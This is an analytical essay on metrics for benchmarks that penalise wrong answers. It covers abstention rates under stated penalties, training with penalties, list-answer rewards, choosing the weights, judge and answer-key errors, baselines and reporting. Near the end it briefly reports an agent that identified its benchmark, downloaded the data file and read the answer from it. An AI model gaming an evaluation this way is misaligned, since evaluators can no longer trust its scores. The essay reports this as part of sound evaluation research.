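Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that stating a penalty often has less effect than the wording around it. Mohamadi and colleagues found very low abstention rates, which varied by subject. None of their 11 models abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, with penalties of up to 100 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at 100 points, and DeepSeek-Chat's from 1.6% to 10.9%.

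Accuracy on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74%, so the models may have abstained more because the questions were harder. But GPT-4o still answered nearly 80% of the questions at the highest penalty. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may respond more strongly to penalties.

One response shows that a model can recognise a risk without acting on it. DeepSeek-V3 was solving a word problem about two salaries, with a 5-point penalty for a wrong answer. In its reasoning, it called the question ambiguous, mentioned the penalty and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, but it then gave a number that was wrong.

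*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from each question, so abstaining was always the best choice. The prompts offered 4 points for a correct answer and set a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong one. They also varied in how directly they told models to abstain. According to Moon, the instruction affected abstention more than the size of the penalty did.

Moon's results include a stronger sign that models don't apply the stated target. When the prompt left out the line offering "I abstain" as a reply, raising the confidence target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. One model version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at one target and answering at a higher one, a pattern that no fixed level of confidence could produce.

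Applying the target outside the model guarantees that a higher target never leads to more answers. Moon did this by asking each model whether its answer was correct, converting the response into a calibrated probability and withholding answers whose probability was below the target. When calibrated on the test questions, this method scored higher than the "I abstain" line at a target of 0.5. When calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, it scored lower than the line at 0.75. The method therefore depends on calibration data that resembles the test questions.

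### Training models on a penalty

Training has a much larger effect than prompting. Mohamadi and colleagues propose Reinforced Hesitation, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, varying only the penalty, from 0 to 20 points.

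They then scored each copy at every penalty. The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.837 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. Its answers were the same in both cases, so the difference of about 3.2 points implies that it answered 16% of the puzzles incorrectly (0.16 × 20 = 3.2). The copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 at the same 20-point penalty, because it had learned to abstain on puzzles it was likely to get wrong. A training penalty of 20 was too high, and the model learned to abstain on everything.

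Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics. Each row below is one trained copy of the model, and each column is the penalty used to score it.

| Penalty in training | Scored at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 5 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
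| 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

The copy trained without a penalty ranks first when scoring doesn't penalise errors and last when the penalty is 5 points or more per error. By the tie formula, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 overtakes the unpenalised copy once the scoring penalty reaches about 0.16 points, because it makes far fewer errors and is almost as accurate. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 overtakes the unpenalised copy only at about 3 points, because it abstains on a third of the problems. The smallest gaps in the table are weak evidence, since the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each copy to use.

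These results show that penalties can change the ranking of models that differ in how often they abstain. A high penalty can also make a model abstain on questions it could otherwise answer. On one logic puzzle, the copy trained without a penalty was right every time, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 71.9% of its attempts.

A single model that adjusts to any stated penalty would be more practical than a separate copy for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one by varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. It also did slightly worse than a model trained at the average penalty of 3.6. The researchers suggest that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training.

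Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated targets, also with limited success. The model didn't consistently follow targets it hadn't seen in training, and it stopped abstaining when the prompt had one extra line.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scales the reward differently. At a confidence target of t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a mistake loses t and abstaining earns 0. Answering still raises the expected reward only when confidence is above t. But at a target of 0.9, a mistake loses 0.9 points instead of the 9 in Kalai and colleagues' version, which may keep questions with high targets from dominating training.

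### Training models to give several answers

Training can also affect how many answers a model lists. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²SEARCH*, trained models to search Wikipedia and give every valid answer to an ambiguous question. Their reward for a response with at least one correct answer is

reward = 1 − strength × (1 − F1)

A response in the right format with no correct answer earns a reward of 0.1. With the chosen penalty strength of 0.4, any response with a correct answer earns more than 0.6, whereas SIP-F1 keeps every imperfect answer below 0.6. In the running example, where A and B are correct, the reward is 0.92 for the aggressive answer {A, B, C} and 0.87 for the conservative answer {A}, so it ranks the padded answer higher, as F1 does.

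The strength of the penalty determines when a second guess raises the expected reward. Suppose a question has one correct answer and the model is 50% sure of its first candidate. An answer that gives two candidates, one of them right, has an F1 of 0.667, so adding the second candidate protects against a wrong first guess but lowers the reward if the first was right. The table shows how probable the second candidate must be before including it raises the expected reward.

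| Reward | Second candidate must be at least |
|---|---|
| Strength 0.1 | 2% likely |
| Strength 0.4 | 9% likely |
| Strength 1 | 29% likely |
| Strength 0.4, with F1-Γ (Γ = 6) in place of F1 | 25% likely |

Zhang and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. A strong penalty led to nearly one answer per question, a weak one led to long lists, and an intermediate one balanced the two. The last row of the table suggests that adding a false-positive weight of 6 would make the reward almost as strict as raising the penalty strength to 1.

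At a strength of 0.4, the larger, 7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 1.51 answers per question and gave a single answer to 75% of the questions. It gave more answers where ambiguity was more common, averaging 2.26 on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, and 1.33 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the training data, 27.6% of MuSiQue questions had more than one valid answer, compared with 7.2% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions.

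The model could still be too cautious. On AmbigQA, where people had listed an average of 2.1 valid answers per question, it gave only 1.45. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model gave 1.24 after training with the same reward, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how many answers a model gives.

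## Choosing and reporting the penalties

A penalty strong enough to change how models answer should reflect how much errors harm the people who use the answers. Xiao and colleagues chose Γ = 6 and λ = 0.6 from a pilot study, aiming to rank any answer with a wrong option below a cautious one. They did not base these values on an estimate of the harm each error causes.

### What a wrong item costs

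Xiao and colleagues argue for a high Γ because a false discovery misleads research, while an omission only delays it. This argument is most convincing when a laboratory acts on claims without checking them. If a quick measurement can test each claim, a wrong one does little harm, but leaving one out could mean missing a discovery. They present SIP-F1 as a rule for multiple-choice science questions, not as a general replacement for exact match or F1.

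In screening, by contrast, where reviewers read titles and abstracts to decide which papers to keep, a missed item does more harm than a wrong one. A wrongly excluded paper drops out of the review, while a wrongly included one only adds reading. Susnjak (2026), in *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, therefore gives 1 point for a correct decision, 0.4 for a false inclusion and 0 for a false exclusion. A false inclusion thus loses 0.6 points, compared with 1 for a false exclusion. Susnjak calls the 0.4 a policy choice that other review teams should set for themselves.

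A designer can ask users how many missed items are as bad as one wrong item. Γ isn't that number, because an omission also lowers the count of correct items. If a question has N correct items, a complete answer with one wrong item added ties with an error-free answer that omits m items when

m = ΓN / (Γ + N)

SPM-Bench's penalty is milder on questions with few correct items than its weight of Γ = 6 suggests. One wrong item is as bad as 1.5 omissions when there are two correct items, 2 when there are three and 4 when there are twelve. The ratio approaches 6 only when the list of correct items is very long.

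One scoring rule may not suit every task in a benchmark. According to Epoch AI, FutureSearch's DeepResearchBench uses precision, recall, F1 or right-or-wrong scoring, depending on the task category. This suits the scoring to each task's purpose, but makes an average over categories harder to interpret, because a score of 0.5 means something different in each.

### Setting Γ for lists of different lengths

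Solving the same equation for Γ gives the earlier condition for ranking a cautious answer first, written in terms of omissions:

Γ = Nm / (N − m)

The table applies this to three possible aims. Each entry is the weight at which the cautious answer ties with the padded answer, which lists all the correct items plus one wrong one. At any greater weight, the cautious answer scores higher.

| Correct items, N | One wrong item equals two omissions | Half the list ties with the padded answer | A single item ties with the padded answer |
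|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 90 |

How Γ should change as lists get longer depends on the aim. If a wrong item should always count as much as two omissions, Γ should fall towards 2. If an error-free half of the list should always tie with the padded answer, Γ should equal N, which gives the padded answer a score of 0.667 at every length. Only a user who would prefer one certain item to a full list with one mistake needs the last column.

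Besides the claim that fails on longer questions, Xiao and colleagues make the weaker claim that any answer with an error scores below an error-free answer that misses half of the correct options. With Γ = 6, this is true for every question with fewer than six correct options. SPM-Bench's questions have six options in total, so the weaker claim holds for the whole benchmark.

A designer who uses a fixed weight must set Γ for the largest N if even a single correct item is to rank above every answer with an error. If a question can have up to five correct options, Γ must be above 20. A weight of 21 would lower the aggressive answer {A, B, C} from 0.40 to 0.16 before the cutoff, although a weight just above 2 is enough on that question. Letting Γ vary with N avoids over-penalising errors on questions with few correct options.

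Some preferences are too strict for any value of Γ to express. If one wrong item is as bad as three omissions and only two items are correct, a blank should beat the padded answer, but a blank always scores 0 under F1-Γ. A deduction that can take the score below zero works better here. Γ also treats all wrong items as equally serious. Gupta and colleagues suggest a related refinement for correct items, distinguishing core answers from peripheral ones.

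### Setting λ

The cutoff depends on how much an imperfect answer is worth compared with a perfect one. If half of a two-item list is worth half as much as the full list, the conservative answer should score 0.50. Its F1-Γ is 0.667, so λ should be 0.75. If an incomplete list is useless, λ should be 0, which makes the metric equivalent to exact match.

No single λ gives proportional credit for answers of every length. At λ = 0.75, an error-free answer with nine of ten items scores 0.71, and λ would have to be 0.95 to give it 0.90. A low λ also gives a model more reason to guess the last missing item, so a designer who mainly wants to discourage guessing should keep λ close to 1.

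### Testing whether the settings matter

A sensitivity test changes a setting and checks whether the conclusions change. When Xiao and colleagues tested λ, they kept the conservative answer's score fixed at 0.40, but it should have changed with λ. Since λ can't reorder imperfect answers, a useful test of λ has to compare models.

The published averages are enough for that test, because λ changes only the partial-credit part of a model's score. The three Claude models whose scores exceed the formula's limit have to be left out.

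Among the remaining models, GPT-5.5 is the most sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.4 it would score 0.578, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 0.575. The two tie at about λ = 0.41, and at λ = 0.6 GPT-5.5 scores lower, with 0.594 against 0.646. This change in order falls within the range from 0.4 to 0.7 that Xiao and colleagues call stable. Claude Opus 4.5 would overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro only at λ above about 0.79.

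Testing Γ requires the counts of correct, wrong and omitted items, because a single average doesn't show how much each type of error contributed. Susnjak used stored counts to recalculate screening scores with different credit for false inclusions. In that study, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, screened papers for a review of research on predicting software defects, and a larger model rewrote Qwen's instructions to raise the screening score. Susnjak ran this with four search budgets on five random splits of the data, each with about 1,076 test papers.

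| Instructions | Credit 0.2 | Credit 0.4 | Credit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.877 |
| Rewritten, budget 2 | 0.813 | 0.850 | **0.887** |
| Rewritten, budget 6 | 0.817 | 0.849 | 0.880 |
| Rewritten, budget 12 | **0.826** | **0.855** | 0.884 |
| Rewritten, budget 24 | 0.806 | 0.832 | 0.858 |

When a false inclusion earns 0.6, the budget-2 version overtakes budget 12. It had the highest recall, 0.938, but also included the most irrelevant papers, so it gains most from more credit for false inclusions. Its lead is only 0.003, less than the variation between splits, so the two are better described as tied. The recalculation still shows that the preference for budget 12 depends on the credit for false inclusions.

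Susnjak notes that this recalculation is only part of a full test, which would also have the larger model rewrite the instructions for each credit value. It rewrote them to do well at a credit of 0.4 and might have chosen different ones at 0.2 or 0.6. The same limit applies to any model trained or prompted under one penalty and then rescored under another.

### When the answer key or the judge is wrong

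A strict penalty relies on the answer key being right. The table shows the score a model gets for giving the true answer when the key lists A and B but is wrong.

| True answer | Error in the key | F1 | SIP-F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | Omits C | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0 |
| {A} | Wrongly includes B | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0 |
| {A, C} | Has B instead of C | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0 |

When the answer key omits C, a model that finds all three correct items loses 0.76 under SIP-F1, compared with 0.20 under F1, while a less capable model that misses C gets full marks. Under F1-Γ without a cutoff, the loss is 0.60, so Γ accounts for most of the increase over F1. Exact match penalizes the more capable model even more than SIP-F1 does.

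The damage to a benchmark depends on how common such errors are, and few benchmarks measure this. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's audit found errors of any kind in 1.7% of list questions. If all of those errors were omissions from two-item keys, a perfect model would lose about 1.3 points out of 100 under SIP-F1 and 0.3 under F1. These losses are small for most comparisons, but people had already checked and corrected those keys.

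SPM-Bench has no comparable figure. Four models rated a sample of its questions, and their average marks for the correctness of the answers ranged from 4.03 (GPT-5.5) to 4.81 (Qwen 3.6 Max) out of 5, but these marks can't be converted into a share of wrong answer keys. Microscopy experts could measure that share by marking each option in a sample as right or wrong without seeing the key.

Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers research each DeepSearchQA question without seeing the proposed answer. They then compared the results, resolved disagreements and removed ambiguous questions. The questions refer to fixed dates or data sources to keep the answers stable, but the answer key can still become outdated if a website changes or disappears. BrowseComp is a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent that found a correction to one of its answers in a public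 discussion of the benchmark's errors.

Scoring open lists also requires a judge to decide whether a model's wording matches the key, and Gupta and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the judge rejects a correct item because of an unfamiliar spelling, the item counts as both wrong and missing, and a perfect two-item answer drops to 0.50 under F1 and 0.133 under SIP-F1. Gupta and colleagues also found that answers commonly list the same item under two names, which could count as an error. With Γ = 6, a harmless duplicate would lower the score as much as a false claim, so graders should remove duplicates before scoring.

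A judge can also be too lenient, and an error it accepts goes unpenalised however heavily the score weights wrong items. In an example from *DeepFact* (2026), a model judge accepted a sentence that listed Natural Questions among benchmarks requiring several steps of reasoning. A human reviewer rejected the sentence because Natural Questions mostly has single-step questions.

Comparing two judges is an easy first check. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this for several safety tests. The two judges' model scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 on two of the tests, but agreement on refusals of harmful tasks was only 0.69. Low agreement shows that the choice of judge affects the results, but judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

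### Averaging questions or pooling counts

How a benchmark combines questions also changes the size of the penalty. Suppose one question has two correct items and another has ten. Models X and Y each find all twelve and add one wrong item, X on the ten-item question and Y on the two-item question. With Γ = 6 and no cutoff, they score as follows.

| Model | Short question | Long question | Mean of the two | Counts pooled |
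|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.769 | 0.885 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The mistake on the short question lowers the score much more with averaging than with pooling. Averaging makes sense if each question is a separate request from a user, because Y's user gets a short answer that is one-third wrong. Pooling makes more sense if each item is a separate decision, such as whether to keep a paper in a review.

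Pooling also lets one bad answer dominate the result. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 two-item questions perfectly and adds 20 wrong items to the last. Its mean F1-Γ is 0.99, but its pooled score is 0.77. The mean is therefore usually better for a benchmark of open lists, where the number of wrong items has no limit. The cutoff λ also requires scoring each question separately, because it rewards each perfect answer.

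### Scores that require no knowledge

A score is easier to interpret next to what a model could earn without understanding the questions. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. Calling every record unsafe gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

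This beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. R-Judge pools its counts, so the score depends directly on the share of unsafe records.

Two models that behave in opposite ways also get almost the same F1 score on this benchmark, 0.702 for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but, based on the published figures, only about 55% of the unsafe ones. Llama recognised nearly all of the unsafe records but only 4% of the safe ones, so it behaved much like the fixed answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recognition rates, is 0.76 for o3-mini, 0.52 for Llama and 0.50 for the fixed answer.

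A Γ of 6 would separate the two models, but it isn't necessarily the right weight. It would lower the fixed answer's score to 0.27 by penalising false alarms heavily, and in a safety check a missed danger may be the worse error. Setting Γ to 0.5 for that reason would raise the fixed answer's score to 0.82. The more a rule favours finding everything, the more important it is to compare the models with the fixed answer.

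Susnjak's screening data gives another example. About 62% of the papers belonged in the review. If a false inclusion earned 0.4, keeping every paper would score 0.773, well below all five versions of the instructions. If a false inclusion earned 0.8, keeping every paper would score 0.924, matching the best version and beating the other four, so the score would no longer show whether screening was worth doing.

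For select-all questions, the useful baselines are a blank answer, one random option, every option and the most common answer pattern. Xiao and colleagues list a SIP-F1 of about 0.15 for a "select-all" strategy, but that is the score for {A, B, C, D}, which leaves out two of the six options. Selecting all six options scores 0.086 when two are correct and 0.375 when five are. A benchmark should calculate its baseline scores from its own answer key.

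### Fixing the rule before the test

Susnjak recommends fixing the metric before the final optimisation and publishing it with the results. Otherwise a designer could try several weights and keep the one that favours a preferred model. Benchmark designers should likewise fix Γ, λ and the rules for blanks, duplicates and unreadable answers in advance, and publish them with the results.

The prompt should state the rule too. If Γ varies with list length, the prompt should give the formula instead of the value, because telling a model that each wrong item counts five times would reveal that there are five correct items.

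Models often change their answers only slightly when told the penalties, so a benchmark can also run the same questions without stating them. Comparing the two runs shows how well a model adjusts to the penalties, and the run that doesn't state them is closer to how most people ask questions.

### What to publish beside the score

DeepSearchQA is a good starting point for reporting. Besides giving F1 scores, Gupta and colleagues sort every answer into one of four classes: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and correct with extraneous answers. The last class contains answers with every correct item and at least one wrong one. The table shows six of the ten systems. They don't list the partially correct share, so that column is 100% minus the other three shares.

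| System | Fully correct | With extraneous answers | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro High Reasoning | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 High Reasoning | 59.4% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 66.5 |
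| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0% | 4.2% | 21.2% | 50.7% | 40.2 |

The classes explain differences that F1 alone doesn't. The top two systems have the same share of fully correct answers, within the margins of error, and Gemini Deep Research Agent has the higher F1 mainly because it has fewer complete failures. Claude 4.5 Opus has the lowest share of extraneous answers in the table, but this is weak evidence of restraint because it rarely found the full list.

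Two of the classes combine answers that a penalty is meant to separate. "Partially correct" covers both cautious answers and answers that are incomplete and partly wrong. "Fully incorrect" covers both wrong answers and blanks. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found the right spreadsheet, said that it couldn't open it and stopped. That response counts as fully incorrect, as would a list of the wrong airports. Splitting both classes gives six outcomes.

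| Outcome | Running example | DeepSearchQA class |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | {A, B} | Fully correct |
| Incomplete, no errors | {A} | Partially correct |
| Incomplete, with errors | {A, C} | Partially correct |
| Complete, with errors | {A, B, C} | Correct with extraneous answers |
| All wrong | {C, D} | Fully incorrect |
| Blank | No items | Fully incorrect |

Mean precision and recall belong next to these shares, along with a margin of error for the main score. Gupta and colleagues give margins for the classes but not for F1. The number of attempts per question also matters, since the Gemini agent's fully correct rate rose from 67.2% with one sample to 85.7% with eight.

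Results from different sources are hard to compare without these details. OpenRouter grades DeepSearchQA by exact match, and its best setup, with Claude Opus 5, scored 77.0% in August 2026. The blogger thezvi lists 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5 in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* without giving the scoring rule. The models differ, but the scoring rule could also account for much of the gap. The Gemini agent in the table has an F1 score 15.8 points higher than its share of fully correct answers.

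A report should give the rates of correct and incorrect answers alongside a net score, even when that score already includes a penalty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error, so the net score alone would not show that the newer model guesses more.

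As with SPM-Bench, the most useful addition is a file listing the number of correct, wrong and omitted items for every answer, so that readers can apply their own settings. The file can leave out the correct answers, which matters for benchmarks that allow web searches. In another case from *Glasseek*, an agent identified the benchmark its question came from, downloaded its data file and found the answer there.
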